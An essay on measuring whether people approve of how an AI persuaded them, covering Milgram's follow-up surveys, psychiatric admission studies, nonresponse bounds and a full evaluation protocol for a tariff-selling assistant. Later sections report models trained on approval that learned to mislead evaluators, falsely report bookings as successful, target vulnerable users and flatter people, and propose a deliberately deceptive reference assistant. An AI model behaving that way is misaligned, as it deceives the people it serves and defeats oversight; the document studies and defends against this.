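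One argument for using the last answer is that a household with three bills and three months to think may judge better than it did on day 1. But people can also stop objecting because they are tired of the subject or have forgotten the details, and using the last answer would count this as approval. The table of patterns is the most informative result to publish. If a developer insists on one number for training, the share of people who ever objected is safer, because a persuader cannot improve it by waiting for people's anger to pass. The evaluators should choose the rule before they see any answers.

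### Milgram's contented volunteers

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s show that a single favorable follow-up can be misleading. Volunteers believed they were giving another volunteer electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake, and the victim was an actor who protested and screamed. An experimenter told anyone who hesitated to continue. In the best-known version, 65% went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

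The Open University's *Psychological research, obedience and ethics* reports that 84% of participants in Milgram's obedience experiments later said they were glad to have taken part, and 1.3% were very sorry. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* says the 1.3% were either sorry or very sorry, so fewer were probably very sorry. Participants who had obeyed and those who had refused gave similar answers. The Independent reports that 659 of the 800 volunteers gave feedback. If 84% of those 659 were glad, about 69% of all the volunteers were glad even if everyone who didn't reply was sorry.

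The problem is what Milgram had told these people. He wrote in 1963 of a "dehoax" after each session, but Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, draws on archival research by the writer Gina Perry and reports that about 600 participants went home believing the shocks were real. The experimenter had told them only that the labels on the machine were meant for small animals and that the victim had therefore suffered less than it seemed. Milgram feared that the truth would spread around New Haven and spoil later sessions. One man checked the newspaper obituaries to see whether he had helped to kill someone.

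Milgram's participants learned the truth before they filled in the survey. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that he mailed the questionnaire with a report on the deception and "why it was necessary". The sessions had run from August 1961 to May 1962, so if he sent everything out at the end, some people had waited a few weeks for the truth and others most of a year. In an approval-based evaluation, his report would count as a self-explanation, because Milgram himself explained and defended the deception in the same mailing that asked for the participants' verdict.

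Researchers disagree about how far this shaped the replies. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015), in *'Happy to have been of service'*, read the surviving answers and concluded that people were happy because the experimenter had convinced them they were contributing to a worthy cause. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, describes Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz's analysis of 91 of the interviews that the actor playing the experimenter had secretly recorded right after the sessions, well before the survey. Among the 46 people who had gone to the maximum, 72% said at some point that they had not thought the victim was really being harmed, and fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment. Jarrett therefore treats the survey answers as later justifications, influenced by the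 debriefing. But the interviews were about why people had carried on, which may differ from why they were later glad to have taken part.

Self-justification may have contributed too. According to Discover, Milgram linked people's relaxed answers to the mechanisms that had let them give the shocks.

Milgram argued in his defense that the harm was smaller than his critics supposed and that some participants had learned something important about themselves. One of them, a social worker who had gone to the maximum shock level, said so a year later. A psychiatrist found no lasting harm in anyone he examined, but Brannigan (2013), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, notes that Yale invited only 120 of the 780 participants to see him and 32 came. Perry found people who were still distressed half a century later. Brannigan largely accepts her case but calls this evidence anecdotal, since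 she could not survey former participants systematically. Russell concludes that Milgram behaved worse than people had realized but that the findings stand, because other researchers have replicated them. Replication supports the findings, but it doesn't show whether the participants accepted how Milgram had treated them.

Herb Winer, a Yale colleague who took part in Milgram's experiment, was furious for days and confronted Milgram in his office. He came to admire Milgram once he knew the truth, though Brannigan reports that Winer would never forgive him for the ordeal. Winer might well have said yes if asked whether he was glad to have taken part. Several follow-up surveys, with a separate question about the method, could have recorded his anger, his admiration and his lasting objection.

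### Patients asked later about compulsory admission

Psychiatrists admit some patients to hospital against their will, partly because they believe the patients will later agree it was right. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory. It gives psychiatrists a practical reason to ask patients afterwards whether they agree.

*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, published in 1999, examined whether patients later changed their minds about needing to be in hospital. Researchers interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission, about a third of them involuntary, and interviewed 62% again a few weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 now said they had needed it. Of the 198 who had first said they did need it, only 9 changed their minds. Yet patients felt just as coerced as before, and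 their feelings about the admission had not become more positive. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* found a similar pattern at discharge in South Africa, where two-thirds of patients recognized that they had needed hospital but only a little over a third were pleased about the admission.

Other researchers asked more directly whether a compulsory admission had been right or necessary. The largest of these projects covered several European countries, and *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analyzed the project's data from ten of them.

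| Where | When researchers asked | Share of first-interview patients reached | Thought the admission right or necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten European countries | 3 months after admission | 67% | 63% |
| 22 hospitals in England | 1 year after admission | 51% | 40% |
| Mental health services in Ireland | 1 year after discharge | 84% | 60% (72% at first) |

In Ireland approval fell over the year, and most of the patients who changed their minds became more negative. Across the European project's 11 countries, the share of patients who thought the admission had been right seemed to rise, from 55% of the 1,732 who answered after one month to 63% of the 1,497 who answered after three. But the number of approving patients barely changed, from about 950 to 940, while the number who disapproved fell from about 780 to 550. Many patients may have come to approve, but dropout among those who disapproved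 could produce the same figures. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators need to link each person's answers across waves.

McLaughlin and colleagues also found that how staff had treated patients was still associated with patients' approval after three months. Of the patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7% approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for symptoms and other differences. Later judgments can evidently reflect the method as well as the result, although the gap here was modest.

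Some early studies of the theory had a simpler weakness. In one, researchers interviewed 75 involuntary patients but went back only to 35 who had objected strongly. Extreme answers tend to be milder the second time by chance, so some of these patients would have seemed to soften anyway. Evaluators who followed up only the angriest households would see apparent forgiveness for the same reason.

All this evidence concerns people who were ill, and treatment may have improved their judgment. A false deadline does not improve a household's judgment, so evaluators should not expect half of those who object to it to approve later.

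### When people stop answering

Suppose the evaluators question 1,000 people at the last wave. Only 600 answer, and 85% of those approve. That is 510 people. If none of the 400 missing people approve, true approval is 51%. If all of them do, it is 91%. With *r* for the share who answer and *a* for approval among them, the limits are:

lowest possible approval = *r* × *a*

highest possible approval = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*)

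As with people who fail the comprehension check, the gap between the limits equals the share whose verdict is unknown. A larger study with the same response rate would not narrow the gap. For the ten European countries, the same calculation puts approval among all 2,030 patients between 42% and 75%.

Evaluators can do better than these limits if they know something about the missing people. The first verdict is especially useful. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 people approved at the first wave and 300 objected. At the last wave the evaluators hear from 480 of the first group, 95% of whom approve, and 120 of the second, 45% of whom approve. Together they produce the 85%. But objectors were less likely to reply, so the evaluators give each group its original weight:

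0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%

Weighting removes 5 points of false approval, but it assumes that objectors who stopped replying now feel the same as objectors who kept replying, and likewise for approvers. If households stopped replying because their regret had grown, the weighted approval figure is still too high.

People also drop out of follow-up for reasons unrelated to regret. In the American study of hospital patients, the main problem was finding them after discharge, especially from the more rural hospital. The patients the researchers lost resembled the rest on every other characteristic compared, including their first answer about whether they needed hospitalization. That is reassuring, but they could still have changed their minds after discharge. Evaluators should collect several ways to reach each household at the start.

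Paying people can increase the number who reply, and paying more for the last follow-up may keep them in the study. The money should come from the evaluators, and the amount should not depend on how people answer. A £20 credit on the electricity bill would be a poor choice because the household might feel grateful to the electricity company.

The most reliable remedy is to concentrate on a random sample of the people who have not replied. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this approach in 1946. Instead of sending all 400 another email, the evaluators pick 100 by lot and then telephone, visit and pay them well. Suppose 90 answer and 54 of those approve, which is 60%. The estimate for everyone is then:

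0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60% = 75%

Depending on what the ten people who still refuse think, the estimate lies between 73% and 77%, and random variation in which 100 people were chosen adds about 4 points either way. The resulting range is far narrower than 51% to 91%, and the evaluators spent most of the extra money on only a tenth of the original sample. The method depends on reaching nearly everyone in the subsample. If only 30 of the 100 reply, the evaluators will again have heard mostly from the more cooperative people.

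Persistent phone calls may annoy people enough to lower their approval, so the evaluators should make the same effort for every persuader and stop when somebody refuses outright. They should publish the limits next to the adjusted estimate. A developer who trains on the results could use the lowest possible approval, here 51%, as the reward, so that the persuader would gain nothing by discouraging unhappy people from replying.

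### What earlier questions do to later answers

Asking people again can itself change what they think. A household that had forgotten the assistant may wonder why somebody keeps asking about it, check its bill and come to regret its approval. Another may remember that it approved last time and approve again to be consistent.

*Fool Me Twice* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that taking part in one study affects how people behave in the next. In the week before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, people read four true news stories about the campaign and two invented ones, and said which events they remembered. The researchers then told them which stories were invented and showed those stories again, labelled FALSE. Six months later, 630 of these people and 474 new recruits read another set of stories, including a version of one of the earlier invented stories. Among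 the returning participants, 14% said they remembered that event, compared with 24% the first time and 21% of the new recruits. Telling people which stories were false seems to have had some lasting benefit.

The returning participants were also less likely to remember a new invented story (9% against 16%). But they were less likely to remember a true story about the Pope too (15% against 25%), though not a true story about a memorial. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the first study may have made people more suspicious. Similarly, in an approval-based evaluation, a household that has learned about one false deadline may be warier of everything the assistant said, including the true parts, at the next wave.

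People in both groups said they had enjoyed the study, with an average of 5.68 out of 7, and the returning participants showed no sign of lasting resentment. These results may overstate approval of the debriefed deception, because everyone who returned had signed up for the follow-ups immediately after the first debriefing. About four in five of the original 3,140 participants never gave these later answers, and anyone who disliked the deception could easily have left.

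To measure the effect of repeated questions, evaluators can ask a random group of households for a verdict only at the last wave. These households should receive the first explanation on the same day as everyone else, so that the comparison doesn't mix the effects of the questions and the explanation. If 70% of the households questioned three times approve at the end and 60% of those questioned once do, the earlier questions probably made households more likely to stand by their approval. With 300 replies in each group, a difference of about 8 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

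Attrition can also distort this comparison. Households that have already answered twice may be more tired of the study, or more committed to it, so different kinds of people may reply in the two groups. The evaluators should try to reach a random subsample of the nonrespondents in both groups. If the earlier questions change people's verdicts, households questioned only once give the better estimate of approval at that date. The answers from the other households are still needed to show which people changed their minds.

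### Regret about the method and regret about the weather

If a cold winter makes the new tariff expensive, many households will regret switching, even those that nobody deceived. *Endorsement of personal benefit of outpatient commitment* (2003), a study of compulsory psychiatric treatment outside hospital, shows how strongly people's judgments can be associated with outcomes. Most patients did not think the compulsion had benefited them, but those with good outcomes were about twice as likely as the rest to think it had. Their judgment is reasonable because the treatment may have caused some of those outcomes, but households that regret switching after a cold winter are reacting to weather that the tariff assistant did not cause.

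Evaluators can account for bad luck that affects every group by following the control group over the same months. For example, they could randomly assign 3,000 households to a neutral assistant, the usage assistant or the deadline assistant, and ask everyone after the third bill whether they regret their choice of tariff.

| Out of 1,000 households | Neutral assistant | Usage assistant | Deadline assistant |
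|---|---|---|---|
| Switched | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Switched and regret it | 20 | 60 | 105 |
| Stayed on the old tariff and regret it | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Regret their choice, in total | 110 | 130 | 175 |

All three groups had the same winter, and about as many people in each lost a job or had a baby. The usage assistant produced 20 more regretful households than the neutral one because it moved more people to a tariff that one in five regrets. The deadline assistant moved just as many people as the usage assistant but produced 45 more regretful households. Those 45 are the best estimate of the regret its method added, whether because people rushed into a tariff that did not suit them or because they resented the lie.

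If the evaluators had looked only at households that switched, they would have missed the people who stayed and wished somebody had persuaded them to switch. As with the switches themselves, nobody can tell which households account for the extra 45.

News events can make people regret an opinion for reasons unrelated to how the AI persuaded them. For example, someone whom an AI persuaded to support a housing policy may regret it after a scandal involving the minister responsible. A control group that never had the conversation would show how far opinion moved anyway. The evaluators would still have to ask the persuaded people separately whether they objected to the AI's method, because people in the control group never talked to the AI and so can't regret having listened to it.

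### A persuader that stays in touch

A cheerful message about savings can sway a single verdict, and several waves of follow-up give the deadline assistant months to maintain approval. After a bad bill, the assistant might say that prices always rise in January and should soon improve. By the third wave, the evaluators would be measuring the effect of several conversations, but the explanation would describe only the first.

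The simplest solution is to stop all contact from the assistant until the last follow-up. After a one-time sale, the household loses little from this as long as it can still reach the company about faults and bills. Stopping contact is harder for a companion app or a health coach, which is meant to stay in touch. People who suddenly lose it may become upset for reasons unrelated to how it persuaded them.

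In those cases, the evaluators can continue contact with a random half of the users and stop it with the rest. If 70% approve with contact and 50% without, the later messages account for 20 percentage points. Some of this difference may be legitimate, since an assistant that keeps giving useful advice can earn goodwill. But users can feel goodwill without accepting the original method, so the score for that method should come from the half without contact. For the half with contact, the evaluators should add messages from the company's marketing staff to the record of contacts and update the explanation to cover everything sent since the first conversation.

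Until the study ends, the company also should not learn which households have objected. If it did, it could send those households a refund just before the next wave. They might well deserve the money, but the evaluators would record their changed answers as a shift from objection to acceptance.

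## Testing the whole protocol against a persuader trained to win approval

Every safeguard so far deals with a known way of inflating the approval score. Training an assistant on that score is in effect a search for ways that nobody has thought of. A protocol can therefore measure finished assistants well and still fail as a training target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

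### How training magnifies a small error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed an idealized version of training from human feedback. Each possible response starts with some probability, and training multiplies that probability by a factor that grows with the response's reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*β* × reward)

Here *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose one in ten of an assistant's conversations uses a pressure tactic that the explainer fails to recognize. Households approve of 85% of these conversations and 80% of the others. If they had known about the tactic, they would have approved of only 40% of the conversations that used it. With approval as the reward, the formula gives these results:

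| Strength of training | Conversations with the tactic | Measured approval | Approval if households knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80.5% | 76% |
| *β* = 20 | 23% | 81% | 71% |
| *β* = 60 | 69% | 83% | 52% |

Before training, the score is 4.5 points too high, which evaluators could probably tolerate. After heavy training, it is 31 points too high, although the explainer is no worse than before.

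Training can also work in the other direction. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score responses to factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Some responses agreed with the user and others corrected the mistake. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So training on approval should make an assistant more honest if honest persuasion earns more approval than the alternatives. Averages can mislead, because strong training favors the highest scores. A manipulative assistant might earn low approval on average but win nearly everyone's approval in one type of conversation, and evaluators should look for such types.

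### What models learned from approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model to win approval can make it mislead real evaluators. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgment. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the question task, and the share of wrong programs from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nobody had asked the models to mislead, and they did so far less often when the researchers rewarded correctness instead, so the flawed reward was probably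 the cause.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One model, whose booking tool failed, learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. When the researchers removed from the training data the conversations that another model judged harmful, the lying stopped, but the model began to discourage people from booking at all. In a counseling setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not change.

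The researchers had programmed the simulated users to reward bad conduct, so the experiment shows what training can find, not how often real people would reward such conduct. The result still matters for sampling, because if an assistant mistreats 2% of households, a test with 400 will include only about eight of them. Evaluators should therefore recruit extra people from groups they think are vulnerable, such as the recently bereaved, and report their verdicts separately.

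Companies have since reported similar problems with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta built a model to predict which chatbot replies users would mark with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to win hearts, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. The team then trained new versions to write replies that the model predicted would get hearts. The most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often give a heart when they say goodbye, and the chatbot had learned to say goodbye too early.

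OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more public failure, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and most of the company's other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. The company believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own combined to cause the problem. That is a good reason to test a protocol as a whole, even if every part has passed its own test.

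A second signal not used in training can reveal this kind of failure. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a system for social chatbots. The twelfth beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model built from user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time according to one built from internal traffic. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement is a poor measure of legitimacy, but the same comparison would work with approval scores.

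Evaluators should test an assistant both before and after approval training, or they may blame the training for habits the assistant already had. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the common view, repeated in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), that sycophancy increases when developers train on human preferences. It measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open models, using three tests. Most of the sycophancy was already there before preference training began. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models learned from general preference data, not from verdicts by people they had tried to persuade, so the result is only weak evidence about how approval training would turn out.

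Researchers have proposed ways to make this kind of training safer. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that removes just enough reward to stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labeling each training example with how suggestible the evaluator is, then deploying the model with a label for an evaluator who is not suggestible at all. Its test uses one-digit addition, a very different task from selling electricity.

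### Running known persuaders through the protocol

The main test of the protocol is to run reference persuaders through it and see whether their scores separate. The number of people this takes depends mostly on the size of the difference. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates, the number needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist.

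| Approval of the two persuaders | Completed verdicts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 65% | about 135 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |

If the usage assistant scores 80% and the deadline assistant 30%, a few dozen households would be enough to tell them apart. But a protocol that catches an invented deadline may miss an assistant that says only true things and leaves out the higher daytime price. Evaluators should therefore also test a subtler manipulative persuader like this one, with a sample large enough to detect the smaller difference in scores.

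The reference persuaders should also help evaluators separate the effect of the method on approval from the effect of the result. One version of the deadline assistant could sell a tariff that saves money, while one version of the usage assistant gives honest advice about a tariff that turns out to be expensive. If the dishonest assistant scores higher, households are judging their bills rather than how they were persuaded. The evaluators could also build two honest assistants, one charming and one dry, to measure how much charm alone raises approval. Hewitt and colleagues found that six AI models had similar effects on people's opinions but received substantially different ratings for how accurate, compelling and enjoyable they seemed.

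Persuaders that evaluators build themselves may be unusually easy to catch. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately built to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model, which had learned to mislead during ordinary training. Evaluators should therefore also train a persuader to win approval under the protocol, in a closed study with volunteers and imaginary purchases.

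Nobody will have chosen this persuader's method, so auditors have to work out afterwards what it did. A tariff is a good subject for this because they can check claims against the published terms and calculate each household's costs. They can then measure how often flawed persuasion gets through:

false approval rate = flawed conversations that households approved / all flawed conversations

A conversation counts as flawed if the auditors find a false statement or an omission that could have changed the decision. If the false approval rate rises from 20% before training to 45% afterwards, the persuader has become better at getting past the protocol. Evaluators should also report the total number of flawed conversations, since training might also reduce that number.

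### Removing one safeguard at a time

Once the full protocol separates the reference persuaders, evaluators can remove one safeguard at a time and see how much the gap shrinks. The results might look like this:

| Version of the protocol | Usage assistant | Deadline assistant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Each assistant explains itself | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
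| No comprehension check | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| No effort to reach people who don't reply | 81% | 36% | 45 points |
| Same follow-up date for everyone | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

In this example, the independent explanation contributes most. Random follow-up dates seem to contribute nothing, but only because the deadline assistant does not plan around the date. To test that safeguard, evaluators would need a persuader that plans around it. Two safeguards can also prevent the same failure, so that removing either one has no effect but removing both makes the protocol fail badly. Before dropping two safeguards to save money, evaluators should test the protocol without both.

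These comparisons need many people because each one compares two gaps. Detecting the 10-point contribution of the comprehension check takes about 600 verdicts in each of four groups. Testing all four removals in the table would take about 6,000 verdicts if every comparison reused the two groups that had the full protocol. Switching each safeguard on or off at random for every household would reduce the total to about 2,400, because each verdict would help to measure every safeguard. But this design measures what a safeguard adds when most households have an incomplete protocol, which may differ from what it adds to the full one.

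### Automated detectors and simulated approvers

Asking thousands of people is slow, so a developer might prefer software that detects manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested this approach with PUPPET, a set of conversations in which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

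Shen and colleagues applied nine measures from existing tools for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight had no significant relationship with how far people's beliefs had moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak one (0.14). They point out that the tools may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is a different task from measuring belief change. The tools might also predict approval verdicts better than belief change, since both the tools and the verdicts concern the method of persuasion, but the study did not collect such verdicts. A detector could help an explainer find passages worth checking, but a persuader may have had substantial influence even if the detector finds nothing.

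Another possible shortcut is a panel of simulated approvers, in which language models read the explanation and answer as households would. PUPPET also gives reason for caution about this shortcut. Four models predicted each person's final belief from the conversation and the person's starting belief. Their predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46, and adding personal profiles made little consistent difference. The typical error was 20 to 22 points, while the real shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so assuming that everyone moved by the average amount would have been almost as accurate as using the models.

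Averaging over a large panel of simulated households removes random errors but not systematic ones. In PUPPET, GPT-4o underestimated people's shifts by 1.3 points on average, while Llama overestimated them by 2.8. These biases are small, but a bias that differs between persuaders would distort the comparison between them. Llama's predictions were also significantly less accurate when the chatbot's aim was harmful. A simulated panel with a similar weakness could make a manipulative persuader look better or worse than it is.

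Evaluators can correct a simulated panel's approval rate using verdicts from real people. Suppose the panel gives 72% approval across 10,000 conversations. On a random 300 of these, it gives 70%, but the actual households give 58%. Subtracting the 12-point error from 72% gives an estimate of 60%. Using the panel this way reduces the number of real people needed by at most a share of *r*², where *r* is the correlation between simulated and real verdicts. If models predicted approval as well as they predicted belief change in PUPPET, *r* would be about 0.45 and the reduction at most about 20%, so a test that needed 135 people per group would still need at least about 108.

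Simulated approvers are useful for finding confusing questions and early comparisons of wording. They are a bad training target because a persuader would learn whatever fools the simulation. Even Meta's heart predictor, with its correlation of 0.95, did not prevent this.

### Deliberative polls as an outside check

DeliberationBench evaluates an AI's influence by comparing it with deliberative polls, without relying on approval. Hewitt and colleagues compared how opinion moved on each proposal in four American polls from 2019 to 2023 with how it moved when people discussed the same proposals with an AI. The two sets of changes were positively related, both for proposals on American politics and for proposals on how chatbots should behave. There was no sign of this relationship among people who talked to the AI about travel instead. Unlike the AI conversations, the polls brought Democrats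 and Republicans closer together. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but they did not test this.

This test could usefully warn evaluators about a political persuader. If approval rises during training while the persuader's influence moves further from what people conclude after deliberating, evaluators should find out why. But the test may not be very sensitive. It found no differences between the six models' influence, which could mean either that the models were alike or that the test was too coarse to distinguish them. Running the reference persuaders through it would help show which.

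The benchmark also needs recent polls. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. All the data came from the United States. An AI that gave people better information than the poll's organizers did would score worse for it. The researchers advise against using the benchmark as a training target. No such poll exists for an electricity tariff, so evaluators would need their own comparison group.

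### A full protocol for the tariff

The full version tests a new assistant, the candidate, against three others: the usage assistant, the deadline assistant and a neutral one that only answers questions. Each talks to 400 households, 1,600 in total, so more than a quarter of each group can drop out and still leave the 290 verdicts per group needed to tell 80% approval from 70%.

An outside body runs the study. It assigns households to assistants at random, keeps the households' names and asks the questions. The electricity company supplies the candidate, along with its instructions and logs, but does not see individual answers. Three explainers from different developers write the explanations, and a separate team writes the comprehension questions. Auditors check a sample of transcripts.

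| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before recruitment | The outside body publishes the rules and gets approval from an ethics board. |
| Day 0, before the chat | Households agree that an AI may try to influence them and may say untrue things. They state what matters to them in a tariff. |
| Day 0, the chat | Each household talks to one assistant and decides whether to switch. The company holds any order for now. |
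| Day 0, straight afterwards | An explainer chosen at random writes the explanation. Households take the comprehension check, with up to two further explanations if they fail. |
| Day 1 | Households reread the explanation and give their verdict. They then see an estimate of the whole contract's cost, give a second verdict, and confirm or cancel the order. |
| After the first bill | Households reread the explanation and answer the same questions, plus one about regret. |
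| A random date in months 3 to 13 | The outside body asks again and keeps the results sealed. It telephones a random sample of people who have not replied. |

Holding the order means that no household pays for a tariff because of a lie it has not yet been told about. Shen and colleagues used a similar combination of consent, limited deception and full debriefing, but did not follow up with participants. Warning households may make them harder to persuade, but it affects all four groups.

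Choosing the explainer at random from three limits what a persuader can gain by learning to fool one of them. If the persuader gets 80% approval with one explainer and 40% with each of the other two, its overall score is 53%, and the gap between explainers shows that something is wrong. With about 133 households per explainer, the evaluators could detect a gap of roughly 15 points.

The sealed wave has a similar purpose. The developer may train on the earlier verdicts, but the outside body opens the sealed ones only after the developer has chosen a version to release. If the developer then uses those results to improve the next version, they become training data, and the next test needs new households and another sealed wave.

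Fixing the rules beforehand prevents a company from choosing a flattering score afterwards. With two ways of handling failed comprehension checks, three ways of combining the waves and two ways of treating missing participants, one set of answers produces 12 scores. The rules should specify which score counts, and the evaluators can publish the others next to it. The rules should also specify what would make the test invalid. A reasonable rule is that nobody may quote the candidate's score unless the usage assistant beats the deadline assistant by at least 20 points.

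The final score places the candidate between the two reference persuaders:

relative score = (candidate − deadline assistant) / (usage assistant − deadline assistant)

If approval is 70% for the candidate, 80% for the usage assistant and 40% for the deadline assistant, the relative score is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75. With 300 verdicts in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.16. Dividing by the gap between the two assistants helps to cancel the effect of a harsh or mild explanation. The report should also give the raw approval percentages, the number of households the candidate caused to switch, and the range of approval rates possible given the missing answers. A score well above 1 should trigger an audit before it is treated as a success. CharacterFlywheel similarly treats an unusually high win rate as a warning.

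The main burdens would probably be staff time and the long schedule. Auditing 100 transcripts from each assistant, at 37 claims per transcript and a minute per claim, would take about 250 hours. Telephoning people who have not replied is slow, and households need payment for each wave and compensation for any loss. The last answers arrive more than a year after the first conversation, by which time the company may have replaced the candidate.

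A lighter version could take a few weeks. It drops the neutral assistant, uses imaginary purchases and recruits 150 households for each of the other three assistants, to leave about 135 verdicts per group. One independent explainer fills in a fixed template. Households answer one compulsory question about the main falsehood and give their verdict the same evening, before seeing the cost estimate. This version is enough to detect a 15-point difference and reject a bad assistant early. It cannot measure regret or show how many switches the assistant caused, and a company should not use it to claim that customers approve of an assistant's methods.

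### When the persuader changes the standard

All these safeguards assume that households judge the persuader by standards it has not altered. Suppose an assistant spends months convincing people that a made-up deadline is a harmless sales custom. A household then reads a faithful explanation of the tactic, understands it, sincerely approves, and never regrets approving. Every check gives the right result. But the protocol tests whether a method meets people's standards, so a persuader can pass by improving the method or by lowering the standards. Approval verdicts alone cannot show which happened.

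This is a realistic worry. The chatbot in the small study by Teng and colleagues made people more lenient about bad behavior after one conversation, and a companion app might have hundreds with each user.

Evaluators can test directly whether people's standards have changed. After the conversation, they could describe one new case to every household, such as a gym that invents a deadline for joining, and ask whether that is acceptable. If 35% say yes after talking to the candidate and 21% after talking to the neutral assistant, the candidate has probably made people more tolerant of false deadlines. This test only covers standards that the evaluators think to ask about. It also can't show whether the candidate corrupted people's standards or changed them with a good argument.

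Another partial answer is to show the transcript and the explanation to people who have never talked to the persuader. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target than users because the model usually knows nothing about them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from independent people produce less sycophantic models than ratings from the person who asked the question, but they did not test this. Outsiders lose nothing by being strict, so they may object to things the household was right to accept. Once an assistant talks to most of the country, there may also be few outsiders left. Evaluators could record how people judge a fixed set of cases before the assistant's release, although those judgments will slowly become outdated for legitimate reasons too.

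Evaluators can also prohibit certain conduct, such as lying about a price or a closing date, even when people approve of it afterward. The deadline assistant would then fail even if every household forgave it. Such a rule is easy to apply to checkable facts but much harder to write for guilt, flattery or selective evidence, because evaluators would have to decide for themselves what counts as manipulation.
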